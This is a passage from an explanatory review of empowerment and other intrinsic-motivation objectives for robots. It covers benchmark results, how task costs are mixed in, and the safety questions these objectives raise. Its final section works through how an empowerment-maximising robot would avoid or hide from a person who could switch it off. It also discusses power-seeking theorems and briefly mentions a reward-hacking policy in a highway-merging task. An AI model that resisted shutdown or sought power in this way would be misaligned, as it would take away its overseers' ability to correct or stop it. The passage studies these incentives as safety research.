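| Cart-pole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.62 (SMM) |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.23 (DIAYN) |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.49 (DIAYN) |
| Gibbon | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.51 (ICM) |

CIP clearly got all four machines upright, which is especially impressive for the gibbon because it has many joints. The comparison with the other methods is less conclusive because it uses height, which a person would want from these machines but no method in the table has as its objective. A pendulum is most unstable when upright, so height on these machines is a good measure of whether CIP achieved its own aim, but not whether APT did. A machine that swept evenly through every height would average 0.5, so APT's scores on the three pendulums are about what one would expect if it was working as intended.

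Empowerment is the closest alternative to CIP, but it was tested with a weaker controller. Both methods had access to the same Jacobians, but the empowerment controller took whichever action led to the highest empowerment at each moment, while CIP's planner compared whole sequences of 128 to 512 steps. On the double pendulum, the empowerment controller settled in a worse position, which can happen when a controller only takes actions that immediately improve its objective. APT used the same planner as CIP and still did badly, so the planner alone doesn't explain CIP's success. But the results don't show how empowerment would do with that planner. Chung, Shah and colleagues' version of empowerment, which searches over plans, would have been a fairer comparison.

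Tiomkin and colleagues had already balanced a double pendulum using empowerment, with a motor at the middle joint instead of the top pivot, so the 0.54 doesn't mean that empowerment can't do it.

The four learned methods had no model of the dynamics and ran with their default settings. Shah and Tiomkin did help the methods that learn several behaviours by reporting only the behaviour that reached the greatest average height. For CIP, they chose the planning horizon and effort penalty separately for each machine. The penalty was zero for the cart-pole and the double pendulum, 2.5 for the triple pendulum and 9 for the gibbon.

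CIP also needs a simulator that can supply Jacobians quickly, which many can't, and all the tests ran in one that can. Shah and Tiomkin want to use learned models of the dynamics, which would be necessary for a robot whose equations nobody knows. They also warn that the planner can get stuck in a local optimum because its horizon is limited, and that the computation it needs rises quickly with the size of the robot.

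### Objectives that depend on experience

Curiosity, state coverage and skill discovery also work without a task, and people often group them with empowerment as forms of *intrinsic motivation*. They differ from empowerment in that the dynamics alone don't determine their scores. An engineer who knew a pendulum's equation, sensors and noise could calculate its empowerment before the rod had moved, but to calculate a program's curiosity score for the upright position, the engineer would also need to know what the program had already observed.

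**Curiosity** methods such as ICM reward a robot when its predictions are wrong. A network predicts the next state, and the reward is roughly the squared difference between the prediction and what happens. At first, an upright pendulum might earn a large reward because the network has never seen one. Once the network has learned the dynamics, the same state earns almost nothing, so the robot has no reason to stay there. Shah and Tiomkin note that a weak network may never learn to predict fast, uncontrolled motion, so the robot can keep earning rewards by thrashing about.

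**State coverage** methods reward a robot for spreading its time over many different states. APT, for example, rewards a state more the farther it is from its nearest neighbours. The original method takes those neighbours from the states the robot has visited, while Shah and Tiomkin's version takes them from the states in each imagined plan. Holding a pendulum upright scores badly in both because every new state is nearly the same as the last.

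Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes coverage, which measures where the robot actually goes, from empowerment, which measures the choices available from its present state. A robot can have a wide choice of next states and still spend all its time moving back and forth within a small area.

Belikov proposes testing whether limited resources would break such habits by preventing a robot from staying in its favourite state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' results in a four-room environment give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Their empowerment agent needed food to survive, but it only added trips to the food to an otherwise unchanged routine.

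**Skill discovery** methods train labelled skills like those in Ji and colleagues' SEE, and reward each one for behaving in a way that reveals its invented label z. DIAYN's classifier guesses the label from a single state, so the reward is

r = ln q(z | state) − ln p(z)

where q and p have the same meanings as in SEE. DADS predicts the next state instead, and rewards skills whose effects are predictable but different from those of the other skills.

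Suppose DIAYN trains four equally likely skills on the pendulum whose motor can hold the rod still up to 24 degrees from the bottom. The skills could each hold the rod at a different angle, 8 or 24 degrees to the left or right. A good classifier would then always identify the skill, and every skill would earn ln 4 = 1.39 nats, the highest average possible. No skill would gain by swinging the rod up. Shah and Tiomkin explain DIAYN's low heights in much the same way, saying that upright is the hardest position to hold and that easier ones are just as distinct.

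The dynamics can't determine which skill a label stands for, because swapping two labels would leave the total score unchanged. Unlike DIAYN and DADS, SEE also uses the skills to estimate the empowerment of the state where they start.

Methods that depend on experience, such as novelty bonuses, can still help the others. When Berseth and colleagues put the humanoid on a treadmill, surprise minimisation alone didn't produce a good walking gait. Adding a novelty bonus improved the gait and helped the robot stay on the treadmill for longer. The bonus made the robot try more movements, and surprise minimisation kept those that led to a stable routine.

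### The objectives side by side

| Objective | What it needs | Typical behaviour | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Dynamics, sensors and noise | Rod upright, ball away from walls | Simple controllers stop at local maxima |
| Causal entropic force | Dynamics, noise and a horizon | Rod upright, particle at the centre | Formula gives no force if the noise is the same everywhere |
| Maximum occupancy | Dynamics, available actions and states that end the run | Pole sways within its limits | Random motion if nothing ends the run; attraction to noise if β is large |
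| Surprise minimisation | States seen in the current run | Braces against disturbances | Does nothing in a quiet world |
| CIP | Jacobians and a horizon | Rod upright, ball away from walls | Planner can get stuck; score ignores whether the motor can correct errors |
| Curiosity | A predictor and its past data | Seeks unfamiliar motion | Loses interest, or fixates on what it can't predict |
| State coverage | A collection of visited or imagined states | Sweeps through many states | Doesn't hold a difficult balance |
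| Skill discovery | Invented labels and a network trained on past behaviour | Several distinct habits | Easy poses are enough for a full score |

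## What does a dynamics-based objective leave undecided, and can a task cost be added?

People usually want a robot to do more than stand upright. An engineer who uses empowerment or a similar objective still has to get the robot to do a job, and has to set several numbers that are easy to overlook when the objective is called "unsupervised". Adding a task cost to the objective has worked in several simulations, but someone again has to choose a weight.

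### No reason to go anywhere

The two-legged walker that Karl and colleagues trained kept its balance, but its objective didn't reward walking to a door. A better estimate of empowerment wouldn't help, because moving the robot a metre to the left on flat, open ground doesn't change its dynamics, and any objective computed from the dynamics alone gives both places the same score. If motion itself raised the robot's influence, it might walk, but in no particular direction.

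Walls and objects break this symmetry, which is why Ji and colleagues' four-legged robot walked to the middle of its arena. But the objective then favours places where the robot has most influence, which may not be where the task needs it. Garg and colleagues estimated empowerment throughout a recording of a four-legged robot playing soccer. The estimate rose as the robot approached the ball, fell sharply when the robot kicked it, and stayed low while the ball rolled out of reach. A robot maximising empowerment would therefore do better to keep the ball at its feet than to shoot.

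### When control and posture come apart

Most tests of these objectives use pendulums, for which the upright position people want is also the position where the motor has the most influence. A good result on a pendulum is therefore little evidence of how well they work on machines for which the two positions differ.

Chung and colleagues dropped the hopper, a simulated robot with one jointed leg, from a height with empowerment as its only objective. It fell over, righted itself and settled into a crouch, which it could hold indefinitely. They were surprised that crouching was more controllable than standing straight.

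The geometry of a leg probably explains much of this. If the leg has two half-metre segments and each leans φ from the vertical, the hip is cos φ metres above the foot. When the leg is straight, leaning each segment by one degree lowers the hip by only 0.15 millimetres, and the leg can't extend to raise it. At 45 degrees, one more degree lowers the hip by about 12 millimetres, and the leg can also extend to raise it.

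This is an impressive recovery from a fall, particularly since the older kind of empowerment controller failed at it, though the evidence is only a sequence of images and a plot of empowerment, with no success rate. But someone who wanted the hopper to stand tall would count the crouch as a failure. The height score that Shah and Tiomkin used for their pendulums and gibbon would also penalise the crouch, even though the robot was following its objective.

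### The numbers someone still has to set

Empowerment has no term for the task, but it depends on which variables are included, how noisy they are, how far ahead the robot looks and how strong its actions may be. Each of these choices can change which state scores highest.

Take a robot on wheels with one arm, which can stand in a corridor or at a workbench. In the corridor, its possible actions spread its final position by 1 metre (one standard deviation) but its arm angle by only 0.05 radians. At the workbench, the figures are 0.1 metres and 0.5 radians. If the two motors work independently, the capacity is the sum over both variables of

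½ ln(1 + spread²/noise²)

With a noise of 0.1 in whatever unit each variable uses, the results in nats are:

| What counts | Corridor | Workbench |
|---|---|---|
| Position and arm angle in radians | 2.42 | 1.98 |
| Position and arm angle in degrees | 5.66 | 6.00 |
| Position only | 2.31 | 0.35 |
| Arm angle only, in radians | 0.11 | 1.63 |

Switching the arm angle from radians to degrees moves the robot from the corridor to the workbench. The physics hasn't changed, but keeping the noise at 0.1 now implies an arm sensor 57 times more precise. An engineer who measured the real sensors could avoid this mistake by converting the noise along with the angle. But measurement can't determine whether the objective should include the arm at all, and dropping either variable also determines where the robot goes.

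Designers sometimes steer the robot by choosing what counts as an outcome. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, by Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020), leaves out the robot's own body and counts only the object the robot is meant to handle. Otherwise, the robot could score well just by waving its arm. This is sensible, but specifying that the job concerns the object is part of describing the task.

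The choice of horizon also affects which positions the objective prefers. On the grid used earlier, a robot at the centre of a closed five-by-five room can reach 13 cells in two steps, while one at the crossing of two long corridors, each one cell wide, can reach 9. In ten steps, the robot in the room can reach all 25 of its cells, but the one at the crossing can reach 41. The preferred position switches from the room to the crossing when the horizon exceeds six steps, and the dynamics don't determine which horizon is right. Chung and colleagues report that their controller is highly sensitive to the planning horizon and that a longer one doesn't always work better. They call the choice an open problem for empowerment in general.

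Limits on the actions can also change how states rank by empowerment. Suppose the motors can influence one combination of readings in the first state, with a squared gain of 10, and two in the second, each with a squared gain of 2. If the noise variance is 1 and power is allocated by water-filling, the first state has higher empowerment for any power budget below 8, and the second for any budget above it. The policy can't be left to choose the limit, because, as Belikov points out, it could then raise its empowerment simply by making its actions larger.

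### Do Lyapunov exponents avoid these choices?

Shah and Tiomkin argue that an objective based on mutual information is biased from the start because a designer has to pick the variables, and that choice constrains how the robot perceives and acts. Their own objective, CIP, is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents of the uncontrolled motion, which are properties of the system as a whole.

The exact Lyapunov exponent does not depend on the choice of units, because it is calculated from the ratio of a later gap between two trajectories to an earlier one. It is also the same whether an engineer measures the angle or the velocity, and it requires no assumption about sensor noise.

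But the exact quantity requires an infinite horizon, and the controller plans over a finite one, so the units affect the estimate by an amount that shrinks as the plan gets longer. CIP removes the need to choose variables and noise, which is an advantage over empowerment, but someone still has to set the horizon and the penalty on effort, and decide which objects the model includes.

### The model and the computation

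A robot that plans with a written cost also needs a model, but errors in the model do less damage than they do with empowerment. If the model omits a wall, the robot may make a bad plan, but once it reaches the wall, its sensors show where it is and the cost function scores that position correctly. Empowerment depends on what the robot could do next, which the robot has to predict from its model. If the model omits the wall, the robot will count five reachable cells instead of four, even while touching the wall. Reinforcement learning with a written reward needs no model.

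Learning to estimate empowerment from experience has a similar difficulty. Dai and colleagues found that a robot arm acting at random spends most of its time in empty space, where its actions have no effect on the object. Almost all of the estimator's training examples therefore have zero empowerment. They had to use a curiosity reward early in training to get the arm to touch things.

Empowerment also takes more computation. To score a plan with an ordinary cost, a program simulates the plan and adds up the cost of each step. With empowerment, it must also compute how every action in the plan affects the final state. Chung and colleagues needed many parallel simulations, especially for complex machines. They acknowledge that the same kind of planner can often solve walking and dexterous manipulation with fewer simulations when it has a well-designed task cost.

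### Stuck at the dial

If a robot can turn a dial to any of 1,000 positions in one move, the dial alone gives it almost 10 bits of empowerment. On an empty floor, it would have to look 22 steps ahead to have as many possible outcomes. For this reason, Belikov warns that an agent could become fixated on a switch with many settings, and compares it to a person hooked on a computer game. An agent with a notebook might also fill it with random symbols, and two agents that answered each other predictably could both score highly by exchanging meaningless messages.

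A screen of flashing random images can trap an agent driven by curiosity, but it gives no empowerment because the agent's actions don't affect it. However, Belikov thinks that such problems affect all information-based rewards and that changing the agent probably won't solve them. This is the reason for the proposal to limit the agent's resources, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' results already cast doubt on that proposal.

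A designer could exclude the dial from the variables the objective counts, but would have to notice the problem first. The property that attracts a robot to a dial also attracts it to a useful tool.

### What can a robot learn before it has a task?

The missing task may matter less if the robot can learn a range of skills first and receive a reward function later. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) worked out the limits of this approach for methods such as DIAYN, which maximise the mutual information between a skill and the states it visits.

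They describe each policy by the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later visits discounted. Each policy is then a point, and the set of all possible policies is a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, total reward is linear in these shares, as in Skalse and colleagues' proof, so some policy at a corner is optimal. Every corner is also optimal for some reward, so a robot prepared for every task would need a skill for each corner.

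Skill learning finds only some of them. The mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's shares and the average shares of all the skills. Raising it means keeping the policies furthest from the average and dropping the rest. Consider a robot with three habits, which it can also mix:

| Habit | Left room | Right room | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
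| 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The average of habits 1 and 2 is 45%, 45% and 10%. Habits 1 and 2 are each 0.62 nats from this average, while habit 3 is only 0.04 nats from it. Skill learning therefore keeps the first two and gives the third a probability of zero. If someone later rewards the robot for time in the hall, the best policy is habit 3, which the robot hasn't learned.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, barring coincidences in these distances, there are at most as many distinct skills as states. The number of corners can be as large as the number of actions raised to the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that means at most 10 skills for up to 1,024 corners. Training more skills would only produce duplicates. In a large environment, this limit is far above the number of skills anyone would train, so it matters less than the finding that the omitted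 policies can be ones people want.

They also prove something more encouraging. Suppose the robot starts from some distribution over states and then adapts to a new reward, paying a price for moving away from where it started. The total loss is

(reward it still misses after adapting) + (divergence of its new distribution from the starting one)

If the reward is the worst possible one for the robot, the best starting point is the average distribution of the learned skills. In the example, this puts the robot within 0.62 nats of every habit. If it started from habit 3, habits 1 and 2 would be 0.66 nats away.

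So the skills may not solve the later task, but their average is a good starting point for learning it. This holds only for idealised learning, in which the robot adjusts its distribution over states directly and exactly. A real program adjusts the weights of a network and has to learn how this changes the states the robot visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic. Preparing for the worst possible reward may also be a poor strategy when a robot's owner is likely to ask for only a few kinds of work.

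### Putting a task into the plan

The alternative is to give the robot its task while it pursues empowerment. The controller that Chung and colleagues developed makes this easy because it already compares whole torque sequences, and a task cost can apply to each of them. Every sequence gets the score

βE + C

where E is the capacity with the probing torques spread around that sequence, C measures success at the task and β is a weight.

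They tested this on three pendulums that started by hanging down. C was simply the number of steps in the plan for which the rod was within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of upright. For the double pendulum, both rods had to be. They compared four planners, which differ in how they draw and update the torque sequences, and measured the percentage of time spent within the target after the initial swing-up. Each entry gives the result with empowerment alone, then with both terms:

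| Planner | Single pendulum (%) | Cart-pole (%) | Double pendulum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50 → 95 | 22 → 79 | 0 → 0 |
| Predictive sampling | 49 → 78 | 81 → 100 | 0 → 86 |
| Cross-entropy method | 59 → 100 | 76 → 99 | 3 → 46 |
| Path integral (MPPI) | 23 → 93 | 24 → 60 | 0 → 0 |

With C alone, all four planners failed on all three machines. None of the sampled plans reached the target, so they all scored zero and the planners could not rank them.

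The weight β was 0.0001, so one extra step within the target counts as much as 10,000 nats of empowerment, far more than the difference between any two plans. Empowerment therefore serves only as a tie-breaker. It guides the search while every plan has a C of zero, but once some plan reaches the target, C dominates the choice.

The double pendulum shows this most clearly. Predictive sampling keeps the plan with the best score, so multiplying empowerment by 0.0001 doesn't change the ranking of plans that all miss the target. Until a plan hit the target, the combined controller must have behaved as it would have with empowerment alone. So empowerment brought the two rods close enough for some plan to reach the target, although on its own it never kept them there.

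These results support a division of labour in which a person writes a simple test of success and the dynamics guide the search towards it. However, this approach still depends heavily on the planner, as the two zeros for the double pendulum show. Chung and colleagues also compared their method with a deliberately uninformative cost, not with the ordinary quadratic cost or Tedrake's energy rule, so the table doesn't show that empowerment guides a pendulum better than a formula a person could write in a few minutes. The goal is again the upright position, where empowerment already leads. A task that required the hopper to leave its crouch would be more informative.

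### Mixing the two during learning

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, build the mixture into reinforcement learning. Their policy π maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ [ αR(s, a) + β ln ( p(a | s′, s)/π(a | s) ) ]

where R is the task reward and p(a | s′, s) is the probability that action a led from state s to state s′. The second term averages to the mutual information between the action and the next state. With β at zero this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with α at zero the robot pursues only empowerment. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the mixture has a single well-defined value function and that repeated application of its recursion converges to it.

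In this version, the same policy both acts and probes. An action that the robot always takes carries no information, so the second term rewards the robot for varying its actions, even when the task requires a precise movement. The second version avoids this by learning empowerment separately and adding it to the task reward as a bonus for each state.

On simulated robots, both versions often learned faster at the start than standard methods. The first helped a four-legged robot in particular, and the second helped a hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, though, neither consistently beat soft actor-critic, one of the methods they compared with. Their explanation is that the task may give high rewards in states with little empowerment, so that the two signals partly conflict. (Their main plots show the highest average reward reached so far, which can't fall if the robot later gets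 worse, but they also give the ordinary scores.)

Dai and colleagues had better results on tasks that mainly require controlling an object. Simulated arms received a reward only for lifting an object above a certain height. Without a bonus, one of the arms learned almost nothing in its three tasks. With empowerment as the bonus, the arms learned faster than with either of two curiosity-based bonuses in all four tasks, and the advantage was larger for a cylinder and a sphere than for a box. They suggest that round objects roll away from a robot that only seeks novelty. The arm trained with empowerment was the only one that learned to pick up the cylinder from above without first knocking it over.

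In a harder task, half of the target positions were in the air. A method that learns from failed attempts by treating their end points as goals levelled off at about 50% success, probably because it learned only to push. With empowerment, success reached nearly 100%, but in only three of the ten runs.

### Who sets the weight?

Suppose a robot on the grid gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a goal in a corner, plus β times its one-step empowerment in nats. The corner has three reachable cells and open space has five, so in the long run the robot compares

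1 + β ln 3 with β ln 5

The robot stays at the goal only if the weight β is less than 1.96. If the designer switches to five-step empowerment, the corner has 21 reachable cells and open space has 61, and the limit falls to 0.94. A weight of 1.5 would work with the short horizon but make the robot leave the goal with the long one. The right weight depends on all the hidden choices described above, and the designer has to find it for each task, much as with the terms of an ordinary cost function.

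In practice, researchers choose the weight by trying several values. Garg and colleagues tried weights of 3, 10 and 30 for their exploration bonus. When a gripper had to move a cube, 10 worked best and 3 barely helped, while in a maze all three helped. They also reduced the weight steadily to zero over the first half of training, because this worked better than keeping it constant. Dai and colleagues' program automatically shifts weight from curiosity to empowerment, but they set the scale of the lifting reward by hand, with larger values for the harder tasks. Leibfried and colleagues left the question of how to vary the weight during training to future work.

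A bonus that fades to zero can't affect what counts as optimal at the end, but it also stops helping. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the bonus and extends potential-based shaping so that the bonuses over a whole episode add up to a total that the agent's actions can't change. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.99, a penalty of 1.07 cancels a bonus of 1 received seven steps earlier. The agent still gets the bonus when it is useful as a hint, but can't gain by collecting bonuses instead of doing its task. In two small grid worlds, this stopped agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes helped them learn faster.

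The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what happens later, and Forbes and colleagues say that most empowerment-based bonuses don't meet this condition. Many of them score an action by how well a network can guess it from a state that comes afterwards. But if an engineer can compute empowerment from the dynamics, it is just a number attached to each state, and the older theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell already covers it. The bonus for moving from s to s′ would be

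β [γE(s′) − E(s)]

With this bonus, the robot on the grid should stay at its corner whatever the value of β.

Because the bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged, it can't choose between them. The three-link arm from earlier had many postures that reached its target equally well, and a designer might want to use empowerment to pick the one that leaves the arm most freedom to move. For that, the designer needs an ordinary sum with a small weight, as in Chung and colleagues' controller.

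The guarantee also applies only to the reward as written. In Pan and colleagues' highway-merging task, average speed was a proxy for short commutes, and the best policy under that reward was to leave the car waiting on the ramp. A bonus that doesn't change the best policy might help the program learn faster, but it wouldn't correct this behavior.

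## Is it safe for a robot to maximise its own control, or a person's?

A robot that maximises its own empowerment loses everything it is rewarded for when someone switches it off. This hardly matters for a pendulum, whose motor can't stop anyone from unplugging it, but it could be a serious problem for a more capable machine. Some researchers have proposed that robots should maximise a person's empowerment instead. That is probably safer for the person, but it can leave other people nearby with less control, and a person with many options may still not get what they want.

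### A robot near an off switch

The robot on the grid can reach five cells from open space, so its one-step empowerment there is 2.32 bits. Suppose a person beside it will switch it off before its next move with probability q, after which its sensor reads only "off". Its choice of move then makes a difference only if it stays on, so its empowerment is

(1 − q) × 2.32 bits

If q is above about 0.32, the robot's empowerment is less than the 1.58 bits it would have in a corner far from the person, so a robot that maximised empowerment would move to that corner.

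Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot that shuts down automatically when it is too close to a person. The robot's empowerment was zero within the shutdown distance, and also depended on how it expected the person to move. They describe a similar problem with a companion character in a computer game. The companion's model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting an arrow that would kill the companion, so the companion always avoided standing in the line of fire. Its designers made it less inclined to flee by adding a "trust" assumption that the player would never choose an action that killed it.

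The trust assumption changes what the companion predicts, but not its objective. If a person intends to switch a robot off, an accurate model would bring the avoidance back.

Salge and Polani also describe a test in which a physical robot followed a person under a hard-coded rule while trying to keep its own empowerment high. The robot avoided a narrow passage between them because it would have restricted the robot's movement.

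### Control as a means to something else

A robot with an ordinary task may also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't do the task while it is off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. It can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can settle permanently in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Shutting down is best in the two that give it the 3, and going right is best in the other four.

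In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that, for any reward function, the result holds for at least half of the functions made by rearranging its values among the states. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, going right is at least as good as going left for at least that share. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the share to at least three-quarters in a small example with more places to settle. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

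The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that the agent sees the full state, and that its policy is optimal. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward and can never leave the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for discounted rewards, but it requires a stricter symmetry, in which whole paths match and not just where they end. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose reward functions at random. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

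More power isn't always worth having, either. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power is a detour and is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

One definition of a state's power is, roughly, the average reward an agent could obtain from there across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent can settle in any of k states, the starting state's long-run power is k/(k + 1). That is 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The starting state's empowerment is log₂ k bits. Going from 100 states to 200 raises power only from 0.990 to 0.995, but it raises empowerment by a full bit, as much as going from one state to two. An agent that wants options for some other purpose therefore soon gains very little from extra ones, whereas an agent rewarded for empowerment gains the same amount from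 every doubling.

The two kinds of agent also differ in how a designer can correct them. In the example with the fork, giving shutdown the highest reward produces an agent that shuts itself down. The designer has no such option with empowerment, because a robot that is off has zero empowerment, the lowest possible value.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorem gives little reason to expect a catastrophe. An agent acts on its own reward function, and counting the rearranged versions of that function doesn't show how likely training was to produce one of them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person nearly became one.

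Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either designers have an easy alternative to an off switch, or counting reward functions is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do.

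These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast, but they don't help much with a robot that maximises empowerment, because its designers have already chosen its reward function and nobody needs to guess which one training will produce. A large enough Dreamland would probably still work on this robot, since it would occupy it just as the dial described earlier would, but the robot would then be useless as well as harmless.

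A robot that acts to keep its options open might have no reason to disempower people. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering them could close off options, because it would leave the robot fewer agents to interact with. Salge and Polani similarly expect that a robot would be drawn towards a person who repaired it, if its horizon were long enough to include the benefit.

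### Short horizons and weak motors

The machines in most empowerment experiments do little more than balance or avoid walls, and a pendulum's motor couldn't stop a person from unplugging it. A controller that looks half a second ahead also computes the same scores whether or not someone is walking over to unplug it, because that person won't arrive soon enough to affect them.

This is a good defence of those experiments, but a short empowerment horizon isn't enough by itself to make a robot safe. Some programs, including Karl and colleagues', add up empowerment over a long run. Suppose the robot on the grid would collect 2.32 bits at each of 1,000 steps, but a person is going to switch it off after the first 100. It would lose 900 × 2.32 = 2,088 bits. If it could prevent this by hiding for 50 steps in a dead end, where it has 1 bit, it would lose only 50 × 1.32 = 66 bits. Hiding is therefore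 the best policy, even though empowerment is measured over a single step.

Stronger or more varied actuators give a robot ways to act on such incentives, as Ji and colleagues' agent did when it killed zombies. Leaving the off switch out of the robot's model would remove the incentive to avoid the switch, but a robot that learns its model from experience might learn about it anyway.

### Two pendulums and a flock

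When several agents share an environment, each one's actions can reduce the others' control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the other agents' actions as noise. If an agent can produce a variance of S in its own reading, the sensor noise has variance σ², and the other agents add a variance of N, its empowerment is

½ ln(1 + S/(σ² + N))

The upright pendulum from the earlier calculation has an empowerment of 1.02 nats over half a second when it is alone. A neighbour that adds noise with three times the variance of the sensor noise cuts this to 0.49 nats. Each agent therefore benefits when the others have less influence over it.

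The more strongly one agent probes, the more noise the others face, so the agents' probing distributions depend on one another. The program applies water-filling to each agent in turn, holding the others fixed, until no agent can do better by changing its own distribution. Each agent then picks the action that most increases its own empowerment, assuming the others do nothing.

In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each had its own motor, sensed only its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. The result depended on their strength:

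- If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to reach the top and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker one back.
- If the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could get up together.
- If both motors were very weak, neither got up.

"Up" meant within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical, which is a generous standard.

The pendulums therefore sometimes shared control and sometimes competed for it. When both were up, each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum had alone, so they seem to have shared control because they were equally strong, not because cooperating gave them an advantage. The stronger pendulum maximised only its own empowerment, and restrained the weaker one through the tendon as a side effect.

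The second experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. Without further control, they all ended up moving in nearly the same direction, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent could also steer to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Average empowerment stayed much higher, and no single agent dominated.

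In other experiments, some agents maximised another agent's empowerment instead of their own. When one pendulum helped another this way, the second could swing upright over a much wider range of motor strengths than when each maximised its own empowerment. In a flock of 100, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. They lined up with one another while the leader moved the opposite way, so giving the leader more freedom to choose its direction left the others with less.

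### Replacing the three laws

Salge and Polani propose that a robot should give weight to a person's empowerment as well as its own. They start from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a person or allow one to come to harm, must obey people unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. Words like "harm" are hard to define even for lawyers, so Salge and Polani replace each law with a quantity that a robot could compute:

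| Law | Replacement | Channel it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Don't harm people | Human empowerment | The person's actions to the person's senses |
| Obey people | Transfer empowerment | The person's actions to the robot's sensors |
| Protect yourself | Robot empowerment | The robot's actions to the robot's sensors |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them past, but only if they are close enough to cross within the horizon. Their empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them, because it is in the way. When the robot is far away, its exact position doesn't affect the person's empowerment, so maximising that empowerment doesn't bring it back.

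Transfer empowerment is meant to keep the robot within the person's influence. In the simulation with the automatic shutdown, it is high when the robot is in a ring around the person, because the person can then switch the robot off or leave it on by moving slightly. The shutdown also lowers the robot's own empowerment, so the two objectives conflict and the designer has to weigh one against the other.

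Unlike Asimov's laws, a weighted sum has no strict order of priority. In the computer game, a companion that maximised such a sum first escaped death and then killed the two enemies threatening it and the player. That was sensible because the player had more health, but with other weights the companion might have saved itself when it should have saved the player.

Salge and Polani present these simulations as proofs of principle and don't claim that their measures are sufficient for ethical behaviour. They warn that a short horizon makes human empowerment suitable mainly for protecting people from immediate dangers, such as a bullet or a pit. To prevent later damage, environmental laws restrict what people can do now, and a robot with a short horizon would count only the restriction.

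### Helping without guessing the goal

The usual way to build an assistant is to have it infer what the person wants and help them get it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this with increasing the person's empowerment. On a simulated grid, a program that stood in for a person walked towards a goal but couldn't move the heavy blocks that surrounded it. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

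| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Same, but neither candidate is right | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every cell | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster, and it worked better when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the person's goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so both remained stuck. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would have moved the block, because the block limited where the person could go.

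Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander. Each person shared control of the craft with a copilot program that could override their inputs but couldn't see the landing site. One version of the copilot learned only from whether the craft landed successfully. The other also received a bonus based on how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random simulated flights. The bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment, which would have taken too long to compute during play.

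Everyone played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus tended to slow and steady the craft, and people said it made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher with it (an average of 4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

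### Options and wants

The copilot helped only when the bonus had a small weight. Du and colleagues found a suitable weight by testing values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground. Landing is the goal of the game, but it reduces the player's options.

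The same objection applies outside games. Someone who sits down to dinner or goes to bed gives up options on purpose, and an assistant that maximised their empowerment might interfere.

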